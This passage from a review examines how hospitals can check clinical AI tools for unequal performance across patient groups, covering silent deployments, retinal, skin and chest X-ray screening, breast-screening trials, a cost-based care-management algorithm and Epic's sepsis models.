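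Hospitals can also use live data to see which patients get no usable score. Epic advises hospitals to ignore its sepsis scores during a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. This rule excluded 30% of the patients with sepsis at Michigan, compared with 10% at Emory. If Michigan counted those patients as missed, a sensitivity of 0.60 would fall to 0.42.

Hiding the output from doctors also keeps it from affecting the labels. Wong and colleagues defined sepsis partly by whether doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to order both, which makes the patient more likely to count as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy, though they found no change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the new model went live. They couldn't test it silently because the hospitals relied on the alerts.

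*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a silent deployment at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, where a model that predicts length of stay ran on 1,052 admissions over six months. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found that methods for silent deployment differ between studies and are not standardised. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) argue for more local evaluation of this kind in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*.

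*P-WIN deployment* (Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent run in unusual detail. The model predicts emergencies such as cardiac arrest in the intensive care unit of the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. It ran every 30 minutes for 90 days without showing staff its alerts. The 1,005 patients had 99 qualifying emergencies, and the model predicted 73% of them between one and 24 hours ahead. The unit's existing automated tool predicted 39%, and staff identified 23% at their twice-daily meetings. Only about one in 25 of the model's alerts preceded an emergency, and requests for data sometimes failed.

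The model had found 80% of emergencies in older records, so it did slightly worse on live data. It did worst on newly admitted patients, which a breakdown by race and sex would not have shown. The emergencies it missed happened a median of 25 hours after admission, compared with 151 hours for those it predicted.

Tweedy and colleagues also compared demographic groups and reported that the model "exhibited fairness". Its sensitivity was 0.83 for white patients and 0.57 for Black patients, with a p-value of 0.07. If the model were equally sensitive for both groups, a gap at least this large would appear about 7% of the time. This result is not good evidence of fairness. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a gap, the team would have needed roughly 48 independent emergencies in each group. The whole study had only 99 emergencies, from 62 patients, 15 of whom were Black. Emergencies in the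 same child are not independent, so the data contain less information than 99 independent emergencies would.

Tweedy and colleagues acknowledge the low statistical power and recommend further testing over a longer deployment. It would be more accurate to report a large possible gap that 90 days of data could neither confirm nor rule out. The hospital could still use the model. Even 0.57 is well above the existing tool's overall figure of 0.39, so Black patients may still benefit from the change. To be sure, the hospital would need the existing tool's results by race. It could keep measuring the gap after deployment, and decide in advance how large a gap would make it change the threshold or withdraw the model. Because nobody saw the alerts during the silent run, it couldn't show whether staff would respond to them, or do so equally quickly for every child.

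## Screening tools studied in the patients they reached

In screening, which looks for disease in people who haven't noticed symptoms, researchers have studied what staff and patients do once they see a tool's results. A screening tool can fail a group of patients in three ways:

- The tool is less accurate for that group.
- The tool doesn't suit the images, equipment or working conditions at the site, so it gives no result or an unreliable one.
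- The tool correctly flags people who then can't get follow-up care.

A subgroup audit on stored records can detect unequal accuracy, but it can easily miss unreadable photographs and unavailable appointments.

### Photographs that a tool can't read

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, at the back of the eye, and eventually cause blindness. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, often has no early symptoms, so US guidelines recommend yearly eye examinations for adults with diabetes. In many screening programmes, staff photograph the retina and a specialist examines the picture.

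For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that were trying a Google tool for reading retinal photographs. Before the trial, the nurses typically collected several weeks of normal-looking photographs and emailed them together to a specialist, who replied one or two weeks later. The tool could give an answer during the visit.

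Google had developed the tool on more than 130,000 images from EyePACS, a US screening network, plus three datasets from Indian hospitals (Brant, Singh and colleagues, *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, 2025). To protect accuracy, the tool rejected photographs below a certain quality. The Thai nurses often worked in poor light and photographed dozens of patients an hour, and the tool rejected more than a fifth of their images (MIT Technology Review, *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, 2020). Clinics told patients with rejected images to see a specialist elsewhere on another day. Slow internet connections also caused queues. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

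A 2019 accuracy study of stored photographs from Thai patients, which Brant and colleagues list, didn't reveal this problem. In that study, the tool had a sensitivity of 96.9% and a specificity of 95.6% for moderate or worse retinopathy. Running a week of ordinary photographs from each clinic through the quality filter would probably have revealed the problem, though this is an inference. The check would have taken little extra work because the nurses were already taking the photographs.

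During the study, the researchers had eye specialists begin reviewing rejected images alongside the patient's records, instead of the clinic automatically referring all those patients (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, later reported results for 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites. The tool found 91.4% of vision-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked the images, and its specificity was about the same as theirs. But 31.5% of patients were referred. That figure combines referrals for retinopathy, swelling at the centre of the retina, poor eyesight and unreadable images, so it doesn't show how many patients were referred because of bad photographs.

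Unreadable images remain a problem in India, where the tool has screened more than 600,000 people. Brant and colleagues had doctors grade a random sample of 4,537 images from 45 sites. The tool's sensitivity for severe disease was 97.0%, and every patient with severe disease got a referral. The tool couldn't grade 20.9% of the images, and the doctors couldn't grade 13.1%. The tool rejected 32.5% of images from people over 60 and 14.9% from younger people. The accuracy figures describe the easier cases because they exclude the images the tool rejected and those on which three doctors couldn't agree.

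The Indian programme refers people whose eyes the tool can't grade, so a strict filter doesn't leave them undiagnosed, but older people make more trips to an eye doctor, some of them unnecessary. A pilot could have measured the rejection rate by age before launch, and the hospitals could then have adjusted the filter, which Brant and colleagues say is possible. Chen and Chen (2026), in *From validation to public health impact*, recommend that screening programmes report rejection rates by site, camera, age and deprivation. They point out that cataracts and small pupils may be more common in groups that already have trouble getting care.

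A lax image-quality filter can also be dangerous. In *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) tested commercial tools in northern India before choosing one for a public clinic in Punjab. At the clinic, the tool accepted 682 of 686 eyes as readable, but human graders rejected 50, including 21 with cataracts. If a tool gives a normal result for an unreadable eye, the patient may be wrongly reassured.

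The Punjab team did much of what a careful buyer would do. They invited five companies, compared three tools on 250 local patients using the low-cost camera they intended to use, and set up a dark room to widen patients' pupils. Specificity ranged from 14% to 96%. One tool flagged 89% of eyes, although only 27% had retinopathy. A tool with FDA approval was withdrawn because its specificity was too low in an interim analysis, so approval did not guarantee that a tool would work with this camera and these patients.

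The winning tool had a sensitivity of only 68%, and its maker spent four months improving it before it went into use. At the clinic it detected 79% of the eyes that needed a referral. Duggal and colleagues also report a sensitivity of 99.6% for retinopathy of any severity, but this can't be right. The graders found retinopathy in 189 eyes and the tool flagged only 124, so its sensitivity was at most 66%, even if every flag was correct.

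### Eight eye tools on the same London patients

Pigment in the retina varies between ethnic groups and can affect photographs, so an eye tool developed mainly on white patients might miss more disease in others. Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025), in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, checked for this before any national rollout in England. They invited 25 companies and ran tools from the eight that took part on images from 202,886 screening visits in north-east London. The screening programme there serves a population that is 41% south Asian, 29% white and 17% Black. None of the companies had used these images for training or could see the human grades.

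The tools were meant to remove low-risk images from the queue for human graders. Each of the eight found at least 95.8% of cases of proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced kind, and their sensitivity for severe disease was similar across ethnic groups. The researchers chose the number of visits so they could compare the main ethnic groups precisely on this rare outcome, which a single hospital could hardly ever do. The companies that accepted the invitation may have had better tools than the 17 that didn't, so these results may not hold for every product.

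False positive rates varied much more. Among people with no retinopathy, the rate was 4.3% for one tool and 61.4% for another, and a single tool's rate could differ by up to 44 percentage points between groups defined by characteristics such as age and ethnicity. Image quality probably explains some of this variation, because the researchers counted an image that a tool couldn't assess as a positive.

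How much this matters depends on what happens after a flag. In the English programme, a human grader looks at the image, so a false flag takes some staff time. In a clinic like the Thai ones, it could cost the patient a day's wages. A hospital could therefore use the same audit results to accept a tool for one workflow and reject it for another.

Human graders correctly referred 99.4% of cases of active proliferative retinopathy in the youngest patients and 91.7% in those aged 75 or over, so a tool that did somewhat worse for older people wouldn't necessarily make screening less equal than it already is.

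### Skin lesions on darker skin

Tools that classify photographs of skin lesions are meant to help find cancer early, including in places without a dermatologist. The evidence of unequal accuracy is stronger for these tools than for eye tools. *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis* (2025) pooled earlier studies and found that the AUC was 0.07 lower on darker skin. It also found that tools did best in specialist clinics and worst on smartphone pictures, so a patient with dark skin who uses a phone app may get less accurate results for both reasons.

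The training data are an obvious possible cause of the gap between skin tones. According to *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (2026), the widely used ISIC image collection comes disproportionately from light-skinned people in Europe and Australia and contains very few images of the darkest skin. But *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026) warns that apparent differences between skin tones can also come from the mix of lesions, their position on the body or the photographic technique. The pooled figure therefore doesn't show how much of the gap better training data would remove.

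The most extreme result comes from a study by Mitre and colleagues, cited in the 2026 dermatology review. At a threshold that gave a sensitivity of 95%, AI had a specificity of between 0 and 4.3% for harmless lesions on the palms, soles and similar areas in Black patients. A vendor could truthfully advertise that the tool finds 95% of cancers, even though it would flag at least 957 of every 1,000 of these harmless lesions and so be almost useless for deciding whom to biopsy.

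Test sets also overrepresent cancer. In most of the studies reviewed, 30–50% of the lesions were melanomas, compared with 2–5% in ordinary practice. With a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, a tool's PPV would be 0.86 if 40% of lesions were melanomas, but only 0.22 if 3% were.

Newer general-purpose models may not have solved the problem. *Exploring the Diagnostic Capability of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (2025) cites a test of ChatGPT-4o on 324 images with biopsy results. The model was significantly less accurate at recognising melanoma on darker skin. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so this result is weak evidence of how current ones perform.

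A hospital could probably have predicted the risk by checking the vendor's description of the training images to see how many showed dark skin. To measure the gap, it would need to run the tool on its own biopsied lesions, sorted by skin tone. This is again an inference, and sorting lesions by skin tone is difficult. *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* (2025) explains that the large image collections lack skin-tone labels, and that the most common scale, Fitzpatrick's, was designed to classify sensitivity to sunlight. Recorded race is a poor substitute because people of the same race can have very different skin tones.

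### Chest X-rays that models wrongly clear

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, asked which ill patients a model would wrongly report as healthy. They were interested in triage, where a patient cleared by the model would wait longer to see a doctor. They trained models on three public collections of X-rays, from a Boston hospital, Stanford Hospital and the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and on all three combined (707,626 images). No hospital was using these research models.

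In the Boston data, the models more often missed disease in women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. They missed it more often in Hispanic women than in white women. In the NIH data, the models missed disease most often in men and people over 80. This result is less reliable because the NIH centre admits patients whose illnesses researchers are studying, and the test data included few people over 80. Still, it suggests that a hospital can't simply rely on another study's list of disadvantaged groups.

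Under-representation doesn't explain the results very well, because women supplied 48% of the Boston images and their disease was still missed more often than men's. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suspect the cause is the labels, which software extracted from radiologists' reports. As with the leg-artery models, the labels may leave out disease that doctors overlooked.

Another possible explanation is that some groups had less disease. Suppose 100 of 1,000 young patients and 400 of 1,000 older patients are ill. A model misses 30 of the ill young patients (30%) and 80 of the ill older patients (20%). It clears 90% of the healthy young patients and 80% of the healthy older ones. Of the patients it clears, 3.6% of the young and 14% of the older are ill. The model is therefore more likely to miss illness in a young patient who has it, even though a clear result is more reliable for young patients.

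Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found this kind of reversal in their data for both age and sex. They still think missed-disease rates should be equal across groups, because an ill person who gets no care is worse off however common the disease is in their group. This seems right for triage, where the main danger is that a sick person waits.

They are more doubtful about setting a separate threshold for each group. The Boston data has two sexes, five age bands, six racial categories and three insurance types, so a hospital would need 180 thresholds to cover every combination, many of them based on only a few patients.

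The problem has persisted in newer models that learn from images and text together. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) reports that, on the same Boston collection, models with expert-level accuracy overall missed disease at substantially different rates in different patient groups. The gap between women over 80 and women aged 18–40 was around 20%.

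A subgroup audit on a hospital's own X-rays would probably reveal a gap of this size if it used the threshold planned for deployment and compared the share of ill patients missed in each subgroup, as well as AUC. The hospital should also have radiologists reread a sample of the images to find disease that the original doctors overlooked.

### Whom the breast screening trials enrolled

The best evidence that a screening tool helps patients on average comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's public breast screening programme. A tool called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram.

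*Augmentation or erosion* (2026) describes an early analysis of 80,033 women that found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference that could have been due to chance. A later analysis found 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, an increase of 29%, and AI reduced the reading work by 44%. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), women in the AI group also had 12% fewer interval cancers, which appear between screenings. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but the trial was designed only to show that AI did no worse.

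These are average results for women who attend screening in Sweden. They don't show how well the tool works for ethnic groups that are rare there, or whether it helps women who never attend. Even a subgroup of 5,000 women would have only about 30 cancers, too few for a precise comparison. The German study *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025) covers another large national programme, but it probably can't show how results differ by ethnicity, because Germany doesn't routinely permit researchers to collect that information, according to the German eye study *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*.

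The reduction in work may not carry over either. With two readers, 100 mammograms need 200 readings, and a 44% reduction leaves 112. A hospital where one radiologist reads each mammogram starts with 100 readings, so copying the Swedish procedure would slightly increase the work. The hospital might still find more cancers, but MASAI didn't compare AI with a single reader.

The software has also changed since MASAI, which used version 1.7 of Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) reports that, in Norwegian data, version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older version. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers. The newer version was therefore better at recognising cancers that radiologists were already finding, but not the ones they had missed.

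Before deployment, a hospital could run the tool's current version on several years of its own mammograms, including those of women whose cancer appeared later, and compare the results by age and ethnicity. That would probably show whether the tool's accuracy holds for the hospital's own patients. It wouldn't show how radiologists respond to the scores, so the trials are still valuable for hospitals whose patients differ from the Swedish ones.

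### Correct flags without follow-up care

The Punjab clinic referred 64 people to an eye specialist. When the researchers phoned a month later, they reached 28 and counted nine as having followed the advice. They also say that five went to facilities without eye care services, so fewer than nine may have seen a specialist. The most common reason for not going was the harvest, which eleven people mentioned.

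The share of ill people who end up seeing a specialist is roughly

$$\text{share tested} \times \text{sensitivity} \times \text{share of flagged people who attend}$$

Among people tested in Punjab, the last two factors were about 0.79 and 0.14, which multiply to 11%. A perfect tool would raise this only to 14%, while the same tool would give 39% if half of those flagged attended. True attendance may be higher than 14%, because the researchers reached fewer than half of the patients, but even among those they reached it was only about a third.

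A clinic can often estimate follow-up attendance before it buys a screening tool. *Follow-up in a point-of-care diabetic retinopathy program in Pittsburgh* describes a programme in which clinics photographed patients' eyes and specialists read the pictures remotely. Of 2,494 people who needed follow-up, 31% had a confirmed visit within six months, as did 42% of those with vision-threatening retinopathy. If that programme switched to AI reading and changed nothing else, it would be reasonable to expect similar losses to follow-up. A Punjab clinic without such records could at least have asked patients when the harvest was and checked which nearby facilities treat eyes. *Factors associated with loss to follow-up after point-of-care diabetic retinopathy examination* (Bonilla-Escobar, Atta and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of 75 Pennsylvania clinics to study which patients drop out, and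 a health system could do the same for each group named in its goal.

Telling patients the result immediately may help. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an AI eye test during their clinic visit or a referral to an eye doctor. The tool gives a diagnosis without a doctor looking at the image. All 81 people in the AI group completed the test, compared with 18 of 82 in the referral group.

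The tool flagged 25 people, of whom 16 (64%) saw an eye doctor within six months. Wolf and colleagues compare this with 22% in the referral group, but the comparison favors AI because the 25 people knew they had a positive result, while the referral group had no result. Those who didn't attend were more often Black or on Medicaid, but there were only nine of them, so this could easily be chance. A retina specialist's review implies that about 15 of the 25 flags were false, so some of the missed visits were probably harmless.

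Chen and Chen cite a 2026 meta-analysis in which AI-assisted screening improved attendance after a referral. The evidence was of low certainty, and they think much of the effect came from redesigned services and better communication with patients. A hospital that buys a screening tool without making those changes may not get the benefit.

### A tool that narrowed a gap

Johns Hopkins Medicine, a health system in Maryland, began using the same autonomous eye tool in some of its primary care clinics in 2020 to get more people with diabetes tested each year. In the trial behind its FDA authorisation, the tool had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* (Huang, Channa and colleagues, 2024) compared testing rates in 2019 and 2021 at clinics that did and didn't adopt the tool, with more than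 17,000 patients in each year. After adjustment for differences between patients, the change in the testing rate was 7.6 percentage points higher at the clinics that adopted it.

| Patients | With the tool: 2019 → 2021 | Without it: 2019 → 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 45.5% → 57.4% | 40.9% → 39.7% |
| White | 45.7% → 51.0% | 40.5% → 40.4% |
| Asian | 61.1% → 60.9% | 43.4% → 41.3% |
| On Medicaid | 30.2% → 43.8% | 36.2% → 31.6% |
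| Preferred language not English | 45.5% → 47.7% | 37.1% → 37.5% |
| Most deprived quarter of areas | 45.3% → 54.9% | 41.5% → 38.4% |
| Least deprived quarter of areas | 53.7% → 53.7% | 39.5% → 40.0% |

Huang and colleagues emphasise that the gap between Asian and Black patients shrank from 15.6 percentage points to 3.5. But the adopting clinics had only about 200 Asian patients, and Black and white patients had started at almost the same rate. The change by neighbourhood is stronger evidence that a gap narrowed, because the clinics had over 2,000 patients from the most deprived areas and those patients caught up completely.

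The study wasn't randomised, and the pandemic disrupted care between the two years, so other changes at the adopting clinics may explain part of the improvement. Abràmoff, whose company makes the tool, co-authored both this study and the trial in young people. The study also provides no clear evidence of a benefit for people who preferred a language other than English. With about 120 such patients at the adopting clinics, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 15.

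The choice of clinics probably mattered as much as the software. Patients at the adopting clinics had a mean household income of $63,400 in 2019, compared with $90,200 elsewhere, and nearly half were Black. The tool therefore reached many of the people screening tends to miss, unlike Stanford's leg-artery and coronary calcium tools, which would have reached mostly white patients. This is unusual, since *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (2024) reports that under-resourced clinics serving minoritized, rural and low-income communities have lagged in adopting this tool. A table of testing rates by clinic and patient group, made before the tool went live, could have shown where it was likely to help most, and that few Asian patients at these clinics were missing out on testing compared with other patients.

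More testing doesn't necessarily mean more treatment. At these clinics, the test used to be an examination by an eye doctor, whereas someone with a positive AI result still has to go and see one. Suppose 100 Black patients have treatable retinopathy. In 2019, about 45 would have seen an eye doctor. Suppose that in 2021, 28 see an eye doctor directly and 29 have the AI test, which flags 25. If 42% of those flagged follow up, as in Pittsburgh, the total who see an eye doctor falls to about 39. If 64% do, as in the trial, it falls only to 44.

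The result is better if the tool mainly tests people who would otherwise go untested. If all 45 keep seeing an eye doctor and the tool tests 12 more people, it flags about ten, and four to seven of them get care they would have missed. Huang and colleagues didn't measure how many people saw an eye doctor after a positive result, but they recommend that future studies do.

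## Triage and risk-ranking tools studied in use

The Johns Hopkins clinics tested more Black patients for eye disease without having to test fewer people from other groups. But when a tool ranks patients for something scarce, such as 100 places in a care programme, a patient who moves up from 101st to 100th pushes someone else out. Stanford's heart attack tool would likewise have moved ECGs from some patients to others.

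Which patients a model ranks as neediest depends on what it predicts. Suppose two patients have the same four chronic illnesses. One sees specialists regularly and costs an insurer $9,000 a year. The other struggles to get time off work for appointments and costs $7,000. A model that predicts costs perfectly will rank the first patient higher, although the two are equally ill.

### A care programme that ranked patients by cost

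The algorithm that Ghassemi and Mohamed criticise made this mistake on a large scale by predicting spending instead of need. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined it at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. They could see the tool's inputs, its scores and the patients' later outcomes, which outside researchers can rarely do with a commercial product.

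The hospital used the scores to select patients for a care management programme, which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. For patients above the 55th, the primary care doctor got background information and a prompt to consider enrolling them. By industry estimates, US health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

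The stated goal was to find people with complex health needs, but the model predicted each patient's total medical costs over the coming year, based on the previous year's insurance claims. Cost is an attractive but flawed proxy for health needs. Insurers record it carefully and sicker people cost more on average, but among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other explanations for the gap, such as difficulty getting to appointments, discrimination, and distrust of the health system.

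The tool therefore ranked Black patients too low for how ill they were. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

If *R* is the score, *C* the cost and *H* the number of chronic illnesses, the average values at a given score were

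$$E[C \mid R, \text{Black}] \approx E[C \mid R, \text{white}]$$

$$E[H \mid R, \text{Black}] > E[H \mid R, \text{white}]$$

The tool would have passed an audit that checked only its cost predictions, because Black and white patients with similar scores went on to have similar costs. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

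Other routine checks would also have been reassuring. The model didn't use race as an input. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those who qualified automatically, so a reviewer who simply counted patients by race might have concluded that the tool favoured Black patients.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the size of the problem with a simulation. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the next pair to be swapped were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those who qualified from 17.7% to 46.5%. In a programme with 1,000 places, 288 would go from white patients to sicker Black patients.

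A better model probably could not reach the 46.5% figure. The simulation uses each patient's actual illnesses, which a model would have to predict. Sick white patients below the cut-off also never gain a place in the simulation, though they would under a ranking by illness.

### Changing what the model predicts

A second experiment gives a more realistic estimate. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models in the same way on the hospital's own data and changed only the label. They then looked at the patients above the 97th percentile of each model's scores:

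| What the model predicts | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic illnesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients but captured less of the total spending. The lower spending matters because, as Obermeyer and colleagues accept, the programme was partly meant to save money. They also accept that predicting costs was a reasonable choice for the manufacturer.

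However, these programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on primary care. The patients chosen by the illness model accounted for 18.2% of avoidable costs, compared with 18.7% for those chosen by the total cost model. A hospital could therefore have ranked patients by illness and lost very little of the programme's plausible savings.

The doctor's final decision, which hospitals often cite as a safeguard, helped only slightly here. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have raised the share to 26.9%.

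After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the work on 3.7 million patients nationwide and confirmed the result. At the same scores, Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients. When the two teams changed the label to an index combining predicted health and predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to build an improved version together.

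Before deployment, a reviewer could have checked whether patients with the same score were equally ill in every group. This would probably have exposed the mismatch, because Obermeyer and colleagues made the same comparison using diagnoses and test results that the hospital already held. An interviewer might have found the problem even sooner by asking the programme's managers whether they wanted to help the sickest patients or the most expensive ones.

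### Epic's first sepsis model

Stanford's reviewers turned down a tool for hospital-acquired sepsis because the consequences of its errors would be too serious. Hundreds of other hospitals, however, were already running Epic's first sepsis model, which scored patients every 15 minutes. Staff attention is scarce in this setting, since a nurse checking on one flagged patient cannot check on another at the same time.

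Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At a threshold score of 6, which was within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged patients in 6,971 stays (18%). It correctly flagged 843 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%, and missed the other 1,709. Of the flagged stays, 12% involved sepsis (the positive predictive value, or PPV).

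Even these figures overstate the tool's benefit, because doctors were already treating many of the 843 patients. Only 183 of them had not received antibiotics in time, and staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find each one.

Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold suited to a rapid response team, and that ward doctors and nurses should use a higher one to reduce false alarms. It also counted the 183 patients as a success, since the model might have caught people staff would have missed. It rejected the complaint that the model was secret, telling Fierce Healthcare that customers could see the full formula.

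Epic is right that different staff need different thresholds. But raising the threshold can't find more cases, and the model already missed two thirds of them at the threshold tested. Changing the threshold also can't fix how badly the model ranked Michigan's patients. Its AUC, which measures ranking and doesn't depend on the threshold, was 0.63 at Michigan, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documentation.

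Much of the gap between the two AUCs seems to come from how Epic labelled sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict which cases of sepsis doctors would recognise, and when. Singh thought Epic's definition of sepsis wasn't the one that matters to hospitals and patients, though he didn't think its analysis was wrong.

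The model also used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected sepsis. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Kamran and others in which the first model's AUC was 0.62 overall but 0.47 when the researchers counted only predictions made before treatment began (random scores would give 0.5). As with the cost algorithm, the label recorded the care that patients received, and the tool performed worst for patients whose need nobody had yet noticed.

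Later evidence on the first model is mostly unfavourable. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested it in two county emergency departments in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, one of several external validations with disappointing results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a pooled AUC of 0.65, with very large differences between sites. However, Dutta and colleagues cite a study in which the odds of dying of sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after one hospital introduced alerts. They give it little weight because it compared two periods and identified cases from billing codes. If the alerts led staff to record more mild cases, the death rate would fall even if care did not improve.

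A hospital could have asked Epic how it had defined sepsis and its time of onset. It could then have run the model silently and counted only the flags that came before a doctor acted. I infer from the Michigan results that these steps would have revealed the problem before deployment, at least in a hospital with similar patients.

### The replacement model

Hospitals train the second version of Epic's model on their own patients, and it uses a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes. Wong and colleagues ran both versions at four health systems and compared them at thresholds where each detected 60% of cases. Dutta and colleagues ran the second version silently at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham before the organisation considered using it.

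| Evaluation | Version | AUC | PPV at 60% sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | First | 0.65–0.84 | 7–14% |
| Wong and colleagues, four health systems | Second | 0.82–0.92 | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues, nine hospitals | Second | 0.89 | 20% |

Epic's new sepsis model is clearly better than the first version. It also performed well when Wong and colleagues measured it against the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, with an AUC of at least 0.80 at every site. But Epic told them in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

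The alert burden is still heavy. To find one patient who would develop sepsis within 12 hours, staff at the four health systems would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts. At Mass General Brigham, the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms found 82% of cases but flagged 21% of all visits. It flagged roughly 250 patients a day across the nine hospitals, about 29 of whom had sepsis. Half of the correct flags came less than 3.4 hours before the sepsis began.

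A high overall AUC can also be misleading for a tool that ranks patients. Two thirds of the visits at Mass General Brigham were by people who went home from the emergency department, and most of them were easy to recognise as low-risk. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, who compete for a ward nurse's attention, the AUC was 0.75, compared with 0.89 overall. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* similarly criticises the many evaluations that judge a model once per patient even though it makes a new prediction every few minutes. At Michigan, the AUC fell from 0.82 per hospital stay to 0.75 when Wong and colleagues tested whether each prediction was right about the next four hours.

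The model's measured performance also depends on how sepsis is defined. In the same patients, Dutta and colleagues counted 5,832 cases under the definition used to train the model, 3,881 under one used for public health surveillance, and 2,366 under one used for reporting hospital quality. The AUC was 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively. A hospital that bought the tool to improve its quality scores could therefore judge it differently from one that bought it to find every infected patient, even with the same data.

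Under the training definition, the AUC at Mass General Brigham was higher for Black patients (0.92) than for white patients (0.88). But this definition depends on what doctors ordered, so, as Wong and colleagues acknowledge, it leaves out people with sepsis who never got treatment. At Emory, 3.0% of Black patients' visits counted as sepsis, compared with 4.9% of white patients' visits. The Black patients may have been younger, or more of them may have come in with minor problems. The same difference would also appear if doctors had overlooked sepsis more often in Black patients.

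Before the second version goes live, a hospital would probably learn most from checking how well it ranks patients who are already ill enough to be admitted. The hospital could also ask specialists to review a sample of untreated patients from each group for missed sepsis. Both suggestions are inferences from these studies, and the specialist review would take a lot of work.

### Triage in the emergency department

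Emergency departments rank everyone who arrives. Under the Emergency Severity Index, a nurse gives each patient a level from 1 (needs immediate life-saving treatment) to 5 (can safely wait). Moving a patient up a level gets them seen sooner, but in a full department it makes someone else wait longer.

Conventional machine learning models for emergency care can have the gaps between patient groups described earlier, and can also fail when used at a different hospital. Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, trained several on 689 patients from one Korean hospital and tested them on 580 from another. XGBoost, a common type, gave 57% of the new patients too low a priority. GPT-4o, a language model shown 40 similar past cases each time, did so for 18%, although the article's accuracy and error figures for this method don't add up.

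The label is a problem here too. In the largest dataset Lee and colleagues used, from a US hospital, the "correct" triage level is whichever one the nurse chose, so a model that copied every nurse's decision, including the mistakes, would score 100%.

### Changing only a patient's stated race or sex

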